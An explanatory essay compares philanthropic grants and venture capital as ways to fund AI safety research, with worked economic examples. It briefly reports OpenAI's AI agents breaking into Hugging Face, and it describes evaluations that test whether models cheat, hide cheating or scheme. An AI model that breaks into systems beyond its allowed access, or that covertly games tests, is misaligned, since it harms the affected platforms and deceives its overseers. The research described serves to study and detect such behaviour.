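# Funding AI safety research before it has paying customers: philanthropic grants compared with venture capital

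## The three kinds of research and the two kinds of money

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. For much of the field's history, researchers had almost nothing to sell. Donors paid their salaries, and later their computing bills, and received neither repayment nor a share in a business. Venture capitalists, who came later, buy shares in young companies and hope to sell those shares for far more. The question is why both have funded research that had no customers.

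In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for software developers. OpenAI called in two main outside groups to analyse the attack, and one of them, Redwood Research, is a nonprofit laboratory that donors had helped to set up. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked Alexander Berger, who heads the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, whether such a laboratory would exist without donations, and Berger said it clearly would not. Redwood is a grantee of Coefficient Giving, so his answer is weak evidence of what would have happened without donations. But the grants did come before OpenAI needed Redwood's skills.

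### Evaluations, interpretability and formal verification

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, an evaluator might give a model a task and an opportunity to cheat, then record how often it cheats and whether it hides the cheating. Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming (an AI system's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend), described a pilot with OpenAI in November 2026. Six evaluators cover training, testing and internal deployment over four months and produce a set of public reports. Companies that train AI models can use such reports when deciding whether a model is fit for release. Governments are another audience. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* reports that interest from the US government had grown so much that the group was opening an office in Washington, partly to work on government procurement.

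Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of AI models and build tools for doing so. A language model computes its answers with simple units called artificial neurons. Each is easy to describe, but tens of thousands can take part in a single response (SiliconANGLE, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform*, 2026), so examining them one at a time reveals little. Goodfire, a San Francisco company, builds tools for this problem. Its February 2026 announcement, carried by VCAonline, describes a platform meant to let users find the parts of a model responsible for an unwanted behaviour and retrain only those. Interpretability is useful to scientists as well as developers. If a model trained on medical data predicts an illness well, researchers can look inside it for the signal it uses. Goodfire reported early in 2026 that it had used interpretability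 to identify a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Testing a payment program on a thousand inputs shows how it behaves on those inputs, while a proof that no sequence of payments can push a balance below zero covers every input. But a proof covers only what the specification states, and nobody has a full specification of, say, harmless advice, so commercial tools start with ordinary software. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove code safe*, reported that the London startup Sequent had raised $2.2 million for Alan, a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. A company that lets AI write more code than its engineers can read would be a plausible customer.

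### How a grant and a venture investment work

A grant is money that a funder gives for a stated purpose without taking repayment or ownership in return. It usually begins with a proposal. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) calls for projects on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safer, and offers most grantees between $100,000 and $2 million. The first application should take less than an hour, and applicants can expect a reply within four weeks and a decision within eight. Some funders approach researchers instead.

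If the funder agrees, it makes an award. The public record can be very brief. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* gives a recipient, a date (August 2015), an amount ($1,186,000) and a one-sentence purpose, which is to support research proposals on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Larger awards can carry conditions. Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend), explained in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million of its grant is a base sum and the other $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing power it needs. Resolution once used the name Sequent too, but appears to have no connection with the London startup.

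Grantees then report on their work. Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) pointed readers to a report on the group's first year and a half and also mentioned that the group still had room for funding. Finally, the donor decides whether to renew the grant. This decision is the donor's main leverage over a grantee, because the donor owns no part of it. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the example of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its renewal was $68 million over three years, more than twice what it had received from the same funder in the previous four years.

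A venture investor buys equity, which is part ownership of a company. The first substantial round of investment is usually called the seed round, and the later, larger ones are called Series A, Series B and so on. Goodfire raised $7 million in its seed round, then $50 million in its Series A. At the seed stage, investors often have little to judge except the founders. Work-Bench, a venture firm that invested in Goodfire's seed and Series A rounds, says in *Goodfire raises $150M Series B to advance the frontier of AI interpretability* that it had known the chief executive for more than eight years and had backed his previous company.

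Each round also sets a valuation for the whole company. Goodfire's Series B raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, as is customary, the investors bought 12 per cent of the company. Leaving aside later share issues and any special rights, they gain only if Goodfire is later valued at more than $1.25 billion. To turn that gain into cash, they need an exit, meaning a sale of the company or a stock-market listing. A venture fund relies on a few very large exits to make up for its many failures. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* reports that it raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion.

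Resolution's grant and Goodfire's Series B came in the same year and were almost the same size. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) notes that funding on this scale normally involves venture capital. Goodfire's investors received about an eighth of the company for their $150 million, while Coefficient Giving will receive no equity for the $160 million it committed to Resolution.

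### What each legal form allows

An American charity may charge its customers, but it cannot sell equity. Manifund, a nonprofit platform for funding projects, meets most of its costs with a 5 per cent fee on the donations that pass through it, according to Carol's guide for founders on the Effective Altruism Forum. The US tax authority's *Exemption requirements 501(c)(3) organizations* bars any of a charity's earnings from going to a private shareholder or individual, so a share in one would be of no use to an investor. The same agency's *Inurement/private benefit* also forbids running a charity for the benefit of its creator or the creator's family.

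Donors to a charity can also deduct their gifts from taxable income. Someone who pays tax at 37 per cent can give all of $100 in earnings to a charity, or pay the tax and invest the remaining $63 in a company. Since 100/63 is about 1.59, Carol estimates that the deduction makes a nonprofit 59 per cent richer, other things being equal. She thinks the chance of growth can outweigh this, and supposes that a company has an extra 10 per cent chance of becoming ten times as large. On those numbers, the company's expected size is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, against 1.59 for the charity. The company is ahead, but by less than Carol suggests, and it would be behind if the chance were 6 per cent.

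A company can both charge customers and sell equity. A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a company that also has a public purpose written into its founding document. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. Only shareholders can sue if the directors get the balance wrong, and they must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must report to its shareholders on its progress every two years, but need not publish the report. The statute is consistent with Carol's judgement that the form gives directors some protection from investors but does little to make them put the public first.

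Several safety groups have switched from nonprofit to for-profit. Apollo Research left its fiscal sponsor, a charity that hosts projects with no legal entity of their own, and became a public benefit corporation (PBC) because it expected demand for its evaluations to grow beyond what a nonprofit could meet (Apollo Research, 2026). Luthien, a smaller nonprofit, said it switched because the startup programme it had joined accepted only for-profit companies and because grant decisions came too slowly for its market. A nonprofit can also own part of a PBC. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the PBC that runs OpenAI's business, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. OpenAI adopted this arrangement in 2025 to appeal more to investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025).

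### No revenue, no buyer, or too low a price

People often say that safety research "has no market", and they can mean three quite different things by it.

A group without paying customers may just not have revenue yet. Google started without a business model, as Carol points out, but it had a product that people wanted to use, so investors could expect revenue eventually and wait for it.

Some research has no possible buyer. Suppose a mathematician proves that a whole family of methods for controlling AI cannot work. The proof spares other researchers wasted years, and it may protect people who are not yet born and cannot pay her. Once she publishes, those who could pay no longer need to. Companies earn money only from what Carol calls excludable goods, which a seller can withhold from anyone who does not pay, and a published proof cannot be withheld. Waiting will not produce a buyer, so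 equity in the project would never pay out.

Some research has buyers who will pay less than the work is worth. For example, an evaluation might cost $1 million to produce. A developer would pay $600,000 for it, and the published result would be worth another $2 million to everyone else who uses or regulates the model. The work would be worth $2.6 million in total, but a company that relied on sales would lose $400,000 on each evaluation. Cari Tuna, who co-founded Coefficient Giving's main funder, points to this kind of gap when she argues, in remarks reported by Observer, that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful but no comparable incentives to deploy it safely.

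If an organisation has no sales, its accounts can't show whether customers will come later or never. Even one with customers may still need donors. Apollo Research, for example, has paying customers and venture investors but still expects philanthropy to support its governance work and part of its research. One organisation can do some work that sells at a fair price, some that sells for too little and some that nobody will ever buy.

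### Who has paid so far

In the 2000s the sums were small. The best-documented recipient is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's study of the institute's tax filings, found that large donors, rather than many small ones, supplied most of its income. In 2007 three people gave a total of $323,000, including $125,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. When GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, interviewed the institute, the institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. From 2008 the institute also earned money by charging admission to its annual conference, which made a surplus in 2010.

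The first large grant programme followed in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, chose 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Most of the money came from Elon Musk, and the rest from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). Individual awards could be very small. AI Impacts received $49,310, which, together with $8,700 from an Oxford institute, would fund one part-time researcher until September 2016 (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

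Governments and investors joined donors in funding AI safety research in the 2020s. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey with data up to 2024, lists £100 million from the British government in 2023 for a taskforce on large AI models. It also lists $20 million over two years from the US National Science Foundation, though Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of that. Donors paid for early work in two of the fields described above. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Apollo Research $882,000, and Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI, an open research group, $2.6 million for interpretability.

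According to the survey, Conjecture, a London safety company, raised $25 million of venture capital, and Anthropic raised more than $7 billion. A developer spends most of its money on building and running models, so these sums are not safety budgets. The survey estimates, using guesses about team sizes, that Anthropic, Conjecture, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together spent about $32 million a year on their safety teams.

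The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, describes the main philanthropic funders:

- Coefficient Giving, the largest, draws mainly on Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz and usually finds its grantees itself.
- Longview Philanthropy advises major donors and runs funds of its own.
- The OpenAI Foundation includes the safety of AI models in a wider programme on "AI resilience".
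- Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, makes grants and also invests in companies.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- Lightcone Commons, new in 2026, has Tallinn and Moskovitz among its backers and plans four rounds a year.
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, concentrates on academic research.
- AISTOF pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps.
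- Manifund publishes everything on its platform and lets chosen individuals make grants independently.
- BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, makes quick grants to individuals and new projects.
- The Long-Term Future Fund gives small sums to independent researchers and projects that are just starting.

Some names on this list are also investors. Macroscopic Ventures took part in Apollo Research's seed round, which the venture firm 50Y led, and Tallinn's investment firm Metaplanet is a backer of Sequent.

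## Why buyers pay for only part of what safety research is worth

Tallinn and Macroscopic Ventures donate to some safety projects and buy shares in others. Buying shares makes sense only if somebody will eventually pay for the work, and what buyers pay can be much less than the work is worth. Economists explain this gap with three ideas.

A public good is something that many people can use at once and that its producer cannot easily keep from those who do not pay, such as street lighting. Appropriability is how far whoever creates value can charge for it. A baker can charge for almost every loaf, but someone who prints a bread recipe in a newspaper cannot charge the people who bake from it. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke that drifts into neighbours' homes.

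Safety research can have an externality without being a public good. If an evaluator tests a model privately, only the developer that pays sees the results. But if the test prevents an accident, it also protects people who didn't pay for it.

### Why knowledge is hard to sell

Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the classic case that markets underfund research. In "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), Nelson observed that successful basic research often has practical value in many fields. A company works in only a few of them, so it can use only part of what it discovers. It could try to sell the rest, but basic research goes best when scientists choose their own direction and share everything they find, which leaves the company with little to sell.

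In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still held that basic findings should be open to all, because technology advances when many people try out competing ideas. But he thought he had been wrong in 1959 to assume that nobody could patent a scientific finding. By 2006, inventors held patents on purified proteins and isolated genes. A patent lets its owner charge for a finding, but it also lets the owner shut out researchers who need that finding for their own work.

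In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) gave three reasons to expect private companies to do too little research. Research is risky. Whoever pays for it can collect only part of its value. And a discovery costs the same to make however many people use it, so any price above the small cost of passing it on keeps some people from using it. He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, which is used mainly in further research.

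Information is also hard to sell because a buyer cannot tell what it is worth until she has it, and by then she has no need to pay. For example, a researcher might discover how models cheat on a popular safety test. Until she explains the trick, a developer has to guess whether the finding is serious, and once she does, the developer can fix its test without paying her. Arrow thought that buyers might go by the average value of similar information in the past. That would suit an established evaluator, but a newcomer with an unusually good finding would get less than it was worth. Even a researcher who sells a finding may sell it only once, since the first customer can pass it on at almost no cost.

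Legal protection helps only partly, because employees take ideas with them when they change jobs, and a product that uses an idea usually reveals part of it. Arrow gave the example of tests showing that a metal can resist great heat. The tester might be able to charge companies that use the metal, but could hardly charge another inventor who reads the result and decides to test related metals, or the customers of whatever that inventor discovers.

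A venture fund can manage the risk of research by spreading its money over many companies, as Arrow pointed out shareholders can do. But a fund with shares in fifty research companies still earns nothing if none of those companies can charge for its discoveries.

### An $8 million tool

A hypothetical tool that stops AI agents from acting outside their instructions would cost $8 million to develop. Five developers could use it, and each would save $1 million in failed tasks and lost customers. It would also spare the public $200 million in expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability), for example by cutting the chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points.

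No developer will pay more than $1 million, so revenue cannot exceed $5 million, and a company that built the tool would lose at least $3 million. So no company builds it, although it is worth $205 million, or $197 million after its cost. The other $200 million of its value brings in no revenue because the people an accident would hurt do not know in advance that it would hurt them, and nobody can sell them protection individually.

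If the tool cost $4 million, a company could make a profit of up to $1 million by selling it to all five developers, but only if it could keep the tool from any that did not pay. Otherwise, each developer might wait for the others to pay. Developers can avoid this problem by pooling their money, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, did when it announced a $10 million fund for safety research. But pooling would not make the $8 million tool worthwhile for them, because the five developers together would get only $5 million of benefit.

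The tool would cover its cost if developers had to bear $3 million, or 1.5 per cent, of the public's $200 million in losses. Courts could impose this by holding developers liable for accidents, and a government could require them to insure against that liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers an insurance mandate for the most advanced AI. If the developers jointly owned the insurer, a mandate would in effect force them into a joint research venture. The paper still describes public grants as essential for exploratory safety research, which has high upfront costs and benefits that other companies can get for free. The mix of exploratory and incremental work that AI safety will need is unclear, according to the paper.

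The $200 million is the least reliable number in the example because nobody can count accidents that have not happened. The tool would still be worth building if that figure were 60 times too high. If it were 100 times too high, the tool would be worth $7 million in total, and the market outcome, in which nobody builds it, would be the right one.

### What sells and what does not

In *National Science Policy and Technological Innovation*, Brooks reported general agreement that there is little justification for spending public money on research when a seller can recover its full cost from later revenue. Sellers can do that for only some work in evaluations, interpretability and formal verification.

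Evaluators can sell private testing. The work concerns one developer's model, often before release, and a rival would have limited use for the results. The contract also gets round most of the difficulty of buying information, because the developer pays for the evaluator's time and judgement rather than for a particular finding. Arrow compared research contracts to professional services for this reason. (An evaluator in the pay of the company it tests also has a reason to please it.)

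A published evaluation is much harder to charge for. Regulators, customers and rival developers can read it for free, and the developer that paid for it may like it less if the results are bad. If the test itself is published, competitors can copy the method, and developers can train their models on the questions, which spoils the test. An evaluator that depends on sales therefore has a reason to keep its methods secret, which prevents other scientists from checking them.

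Interpretability companies can sell debugging. If a bank's model keeps giving customers wrong advice, a company such as Goodfire can charge the bank to find and fix the cause. A general finding is harder to charge for. Suppose Goodfire discovered how to tell from a model's artificial neurons that it was lying. Once the company published the method, anyone could try it on other models. Goodfire could instead patent the method or keep it secret, but fewer people could then improve it.

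Whether research sells does not depend only on whether it is basic or applied. Nelson notes that most modern science, including cancer research and computer science, seeks deep understanding with practical problems in mind. Interpretability research fits that description, and one study can produce both a fix for a customer and a finding anyone can use. Open findings can also help companies that sell tools. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of public support for computing, argues that open research guides companies' private research.

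In formal verification, it is easier to separate work that benefits one buyer from work that benefits many. A proof that one company's payment software never overdraws an account is valuable to that company and almost useless to anyone else, so the company has no reason to wait for someone else to buy it. Sequent's tool is for this kind of work. A library of proofs that programmers can reuse in many projects is closer to a public good.

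Even if a company could charge for such a library, some of its value would be lost. Suppose the library costs $3 million to build, 40 projects would each save $100,000 by using it, and another 100 would each save $20,000. It is worth $6 million in total. If the owner has to set one price, it earns $4 million by charging $100,000 and only $2.8 million by charging $20,000, so it picks the higher price and makes a profit. The other 100 projects go without the library, which loses $2 million of value even though extra copies would cost almost nothing.

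### How large the gap is for ordinary research

Economists use the term "spillovers" for the benefits that one company's research brings to other companies. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) explains that spillovers raise the return to society but not to the company that paid for the research.

The benefits of research to other companies are hard to measure because research also hurts competitors. A drug company's discovery may help a chemical company that uses similar technology, while a rival drug company loses sales. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects in data on American companies. They used patents to identify companies with similar technology and sales to identify companies that competed for customers. Companies with similar technology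 don't always compete, and competitors don't always use similar technology. They also used changes in tax breaks for research, which give companies a reason to do more research regardless of how well related companies are doing. They found that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the company that did it.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 companies and data up to 2015. They estimated a return of 57.7 per cent to society and 13.6 per cent to the company, a ratio of about four to one. The calculation is short:

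- Return to society: 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 per cent
- Return to the company: 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6 per cent

A typical company's annual sales are 2.345 times its accumulated stock of research. Its output grows by 0.015 per cent when its own research stock grows by 1 per cent, and by 0.231 per cent when the research of companies with similar technology grows by 1 per cent. When its competitors' research grows by 1 per cent, its market value falls by 0.086 per cent, and the researchers assume that half of this fall reflects lost output.

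On these numbers, about three-quarters of the company's return comes from taking business from competitors. A developer that shared its safety research with competitors would lose much of that advantage. If it lost the whole advantage, its return under the same formula would be only 3.5 per cent.

These estimates need care because the calculation assumes that all companies have the same sales, research stock and links with one another. The sample also consists of listed companies with patents, whereas many safety groups are small nonprofits that publish their work. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller companies' research returned less to society because these companies tend to work in technological niches. More reassuringly, when Lucking and colleagues used only the changes in research that tax breaks had caused, the effect of neighbours' research on a company's output, which determines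 the return to society, held up, although its effect on market value fell by two-thirds.

The bigger problem is that both studies measure what companies produce, not the accidents that research prevents. They give good reason to think that companies underfund research in general. But in the example of the $8 million tool, the public gains 40 times as much as the developers, and no estimate of ordinary spillovers can justify a gap that wide. Whether it is justified depends on how much harm AI would do, without the tool, to people who neither buy nor sell it.

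### Developers already pay for safety

A developer might reply that its customers already pay for safety. A company that lets an AI agent handle its accounts wants the agent to follow instructions, protect private data and report failed tasks honestly, so a developer that solves these problems will sell more. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledges that developers have a long-term reason to invest in safety, because a risky release could damage their reputation and their users' trust. It also notes that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking at the time.

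Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled mathematically how much the profit motive leads companies to invest in safety. In this scenario, one developer supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the AI gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for more safety training, which makes accidents rarer, although each extra batch of data helps less than the one before.

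Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The developer, however, may spend too little, because it pays for its training before it negotiates fees with the agencies, and they keep part of the benefit. If better training were worth $10 million to the agencies and the developer could collect half of that in higher fees, it would spend no more than $5 million.

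Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and counts an accident only if it harms a company through lost reputation or a penalty. So even where bad behaviour costs companies money, a developer may invest too little in preventing it.

A company's incentive to prevent harm is weaker still when the victim is a stranger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent. The user gets what he wanted, while someone else is harmed. The report adds that developers have less reason to prevent harms that are spread thinly, come late or are hard to trace. The Hugging Face break-in was easy enough to trace to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI called in outside analysts. An AI system that made thousands of people slightly worse at judging evidence might never be investigated in this way.

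Even when everyone knows that a developer caused a disaster, the developer can't lose more than it owns. It therefore has no more financial reason to prevent a disaster that costs ten times its value than one that bankrupts it. Competition can also discourage caution, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

In *The case for independent AI safety funding*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund names interpretability on small models, defences against adversarial attacks and the theory of alignment as work that the industry largely neglects. The fund raises donations for independent research, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, and it drew up the list when the Frontier Model Forum's $10 million fund was new. But the AI Risk Mitigation Fund also reports that developers later adopted some methods that nonprofits and academics had explored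 first, as one would expect if outsiders produce knowledge that companies can use without paying for it.

Nelson faced a similar objection in 1959, since some companies were already doing basic research. He argued that this was a reason to spend more on it. A profit-seeking company keeps spending on research until the last dollar brings back only a dollar. If that dollar also benefits outsiders, society would gain from more spending. Nelson warned that the argument is certain to hold only if all research is alike, and safety research plainly isn't. Another dollar spent on making a chatbot polite may benefit only the developer and its customers. A donor who wants to add to what developers do has to look for work they would leave undone, and allow for the chance that a grant replaces some of the developers' own spending.

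### Should the state pay instead?

Arrow's theory rules out relying on sales alone to fund research, but it leaves open whether the rest should come from taxes or donations. Governments seem the natural funders if safety research is a public good, because they can tax everyone who benefits, whereas a donor can get the same protection for free by letting others pay. But Arrow concluded that research needs money from the government "or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", and he ended by suggesting a more active role for research institutes funded by industry, government and private philanthropy.

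Market failure does not prove that governments or donors would do better. Looking back, Nelson thought it simplistic to explain public support for university research as just a response to market failure, because one also has to know how universities and scientific communities work. It also matters how funders work, since governments and donors have different strengths.

Donors are usually faster than public agencies. Astralis Foundation promises a decision within eight weeks, whereas an agency often has to secure a budget, publish a call and send proposals to reviewers before it can pay anyone. Donors also started earlier, funding AI safety research in the 2000s, while the British and American programmes described above date from 2023.

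Governments can raise far more money, but they have not always done so. Coefficient Giving's $160 million commitment to Resolution is larger than the £100 million (about $125 million at the time) that Britain set aside for its taskforce in 2023. National governments also have a free-rider problem. If a country would bear 1 per cent of the $200 million of harm in the example, the $8 million tool is worth only $2 million to its people, and a government that considers only them will not pay for it. A donor who cares about people everywhere can count the full $200 million.

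A legislature has a better claim than a rich individual to decide how society should prepare for AI, because voters can remove it. Donors need nobody's permission, even though US tax deductions shift part of the cost of their gifts to other taxpayers. But a government isn't neutral either, and may be reluctant to fund research that could embarrass its own AI projects.

Donors' freedom makes them less accountable, but it also lets them back contested subjects. Arrow cited the economist Charles Hitch, who argued that governments are biased against risky lines of research and tend to centralise decisions too much. A donor can accept the loss from a failed project that an official might have to defend in public. Three people gave the Singularity Institute $323,000 in 2007, when the dangers of highly advanced AI were a fringe concern and an official would have found such a grant hard to defend.

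Governments and donors often pay before there are any results. In a comment on Arrow's paper, Hitch described how the US Air Force had come to choose aircraft from drawings instead of working prototypes. Companies tended to promise too much, and the Air Force tended to pick the most optimistic proposals. A donor reading a proposal for a new safety laboratory can make the same mistake.

Donors are better placed to fund a subject while it is small and disputed, and governments are once the work needs large, steady budgets and officials can point to results. The two can also fund research jointly, as Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation did.

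## What venture investors need, and what early customers tell them

A donor or a government can pay for a safety project without expecting the money back, but a venture fund has to seek a profit because most of the money it invests belongs to outside investors, called limited partners, who expect a return.

### How a venture fund works

A venture fund typically lasts ten years, with three years of automatic extensions, according to *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2016), a survey of 889 investors at 681 venture firms. A company that will take fifteen years to become valuable is therefore a poor investment, even if the fund's managers are sure it will get there, unless somebody will buy the fund's stake sooner.

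The managers also need to earn more than it might seem, so aiming to triple the money they invest is not especially greedy. Suppose limited partners put $100 million into a fund, which spends $20 million on the managers' fees and $80 million on shares. If the shares triple in value, the fund collects $240 million. The managers might keep a fifth of the $140 million profit, leaving $212 million for the limited partners. If the limited partners paid in all their money at the start and received the $212 million ten years later, they earned about 7.8 per cent a year. They might have done as well with ordinary listed shares, which they could have sold on any working day.

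In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) traced American startups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55 per cent ended at a loss. Only 6 per cent returned more than five times what investors had put in, but those few produced about half of all the money returned. The researchers had to make assumptions about the many exits whose value was missing, but a wide range of assumptions gave similar results.

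One successful investment can make up for many failures. In 1999 the venture firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google, and by the time it sold its stake in 2005, the investment was worth more than $4 billion, enough to cover 300 complete losses of the same size.

Venture investors find it very hard to predict which companies will become huge successes. Kerr and his colleagues studied a successful venture firm whose partners scored each company when they first invested in it. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The records cover only companies the firm backed, so the partners may have been good at rejecting bad companies even though they were poor at predicting which of their investments would do best. A fund that can't predict its biggest successes wants every company it backs to have some chance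 of a huge exit, because any one of them might have to cover the losses on the rest.

Investors report fewer failures than the exit records show. Those in the survey said about a quarter of their investments lost money and almost a tenth earned ten times their cost. The survey reached an unusually successful group of firms, which may explain part of the difference. But Gompers and colleagues also found that the median firm placed itself in the top quarter of the industry, so the exit records are probably the better guide.

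### A $3 million investment

A hypothetical company makes an interpretability tool that banks and hospitals could use to find out why an AI model misbehaves. A fund pays $3 million for 20 per cent of the company, valuing it at $15 million. The company will have to sell new shares in later rounds, which the fund expects will dilute its stake to 10 per cent by the time of an exit. The fund wants to get back $9 million on average, three times its investment.

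If the company has a 5 per cent chance of success and is worth nothing otherwise, the calculation is:

- Chance of success × share at exit × value at exit = $9 million
- 0.05 × 0.10 × value at exit = $9 million
- Value at exit = $1.8 billion

In a successful exit the fund would receive $180 million, which is 60 times its investment. It needs that much because it expects to lose its money 19 times out of 20. (In practice, investors usually have first claim on whatever a failed company has left, so they may recover a little.)

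A fund that made 20 such investments would spend $60 million and could expect one success on average, which would triple the fund's money. But if the companies' chances were independent, there would be a 36 per cent chance that none of them succeeded.

Now suppose the company can never be worth $1.8 billion but might one day sell itself to a developer for $100 million. The founders would be rich, and the tool might prevent considerable harm. But the fund's 10 per cent would be worth only $10 million, so the sale would need a 90 per cent chance of happening for the fund to get $9 million on average. If the company needed no later funding rounds, the fund would keep its full 20 per cent, and a 45 per cent chance would be enough. Few startups can offer even those odds. A safety company can therefore be useful and profitable but still too small for a venture fund.

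Venture investors judge each company by what it adds to the returns of the whole portfolio. Kerr and his co-authors warn that these investors may shut down a company that is unlikely to produce a very high return. Its founder might prefer to keep it going as a modest business.

An investor who also cares about safety might accept a lower return. If the fund in the example only wanted its $3 million back on average, an exit of $600 million would be enough. Such an investor could back companies that an ordinary fund would turn down, in effect donating the return it gave up.

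Investors in the survey reported targets that look higher than three times their money. The median investor who used such a target wanted five times the original investment, and the average required return was 31 per cent a year. These figures agree if the investor expects to wait six years, since 1.31 to the sixth power is about 5. But the researchers suspect that early-stage investors have in mind what a company should return if it succeeds. In the invented case, that target is 60 times the investment, while the average target is three times.

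### What a paying pilot tells an investor

Suppose three banks each pay $50,000 to try the tool for a few months. Their $150,000 is tiny compared with a $1.8 billion exit, but their decision to pay is evidence that a large market may exist.

A paying pilot is stronger evidence of a large market when companies without one rarely find pilot customers. In a simple example, the chance of a large market is 5 per cent, and the company will succeed if that market exists and fail if it does not. Paying pilots appear in 60 per cent of cases where the market exists and 10 per cent where it does not.

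Out of 1,000 such companies, 50 have a large market, and 30 of those get paying pilots. Of the 950 without a large market, 95 also get paying pilots. So 125 companies have pilots, and 30 of them will succeed. A paying pilot therefore raises the chance of success from 5 to 24 per cent, and the exit that the fund needs falls from $1.8 billion to $375 million at the same price.

A free pilot is much weaker evidence, because a bank loses little by agreeing to one. If free pilots appear in 90 per cent of cases with a large market and 60 per cent of cases without one, a free pilot raises the chance of a large market only to about 7 per cent.

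| What the investor knows | Chance of success | Exit needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about customers | 5% | $1.8 billion |
| The company has free pilots | 7.3% | $1.2 billion |
| The company has paying pilots | 24% | $375 million |
| The company sought paying pilots and got none | 2.3% | $3.9 billion |

An investor also needs to know why a customer paid. In the survey, 69 per cent of investors said they introduced their companies to customers. A pilot with a firm that owes the investor a favour is weaker evidence of demand than a pilot with a stranger. A developer might also pay for one evaluation to reassure a regulator and never order another. A renewed contract would be better evidence, because by then the customer has seen what it is buying.

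The price would soon rise, however. If an exit of $1.8 billion is still possible, a stake with a 24 per cent chance of reaching it is worth 4.8 times as much as one with a 5 per cent chance. The fund could pay $14.4 million for its 20 per cent and still expect to triple its money, or the founders could raise the same $3 million by selling only about 4 per cent of the company. The founders therefore have a good reason to look for customers first, even if some investors would have backed them without any.

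### Paying in stages

A fund can invest a little money at first, see what the company learns, and then either invest more or stop.

Kerr and his co-authors show why this helps with an example. A project costs $110 and has a 1 per cent chance of being worth $10,000. It is worth $100 on average, so anyone who pays for all of it at the start should expect to lose $10. Now suppose a preliminary experiment has a 10 per cent chance of a good result, after which the project's chance of success is 10 per cent. The overall chance of success is still 1 per cent, but an investor can now pay the $110 only after a good result, when the project is worth $1,000 on average, for an expected gain of $890. The experiment is worth running if it costs less than $89, which is 10 per cent of $890.

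The pilots in the invented case can serve as such an experiment. Suppose the fund is considering eight companies like the one above. It could give each $3 million, for a total of $24 million. Or it could give each $500,000 to look for paying customers, then another $2.5 million to any that found them. On average, one of the eight would find customers, so the fund would spend an average of $6.5 million.

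The second plan costs about $27 million per success, compared with $60 million for the first. But it misses 40 per cent of successes, because that share of the companies with a large market fail to get a paying pilot in time. This is a good trade for a fund, which can use the money it saves to test more companies.

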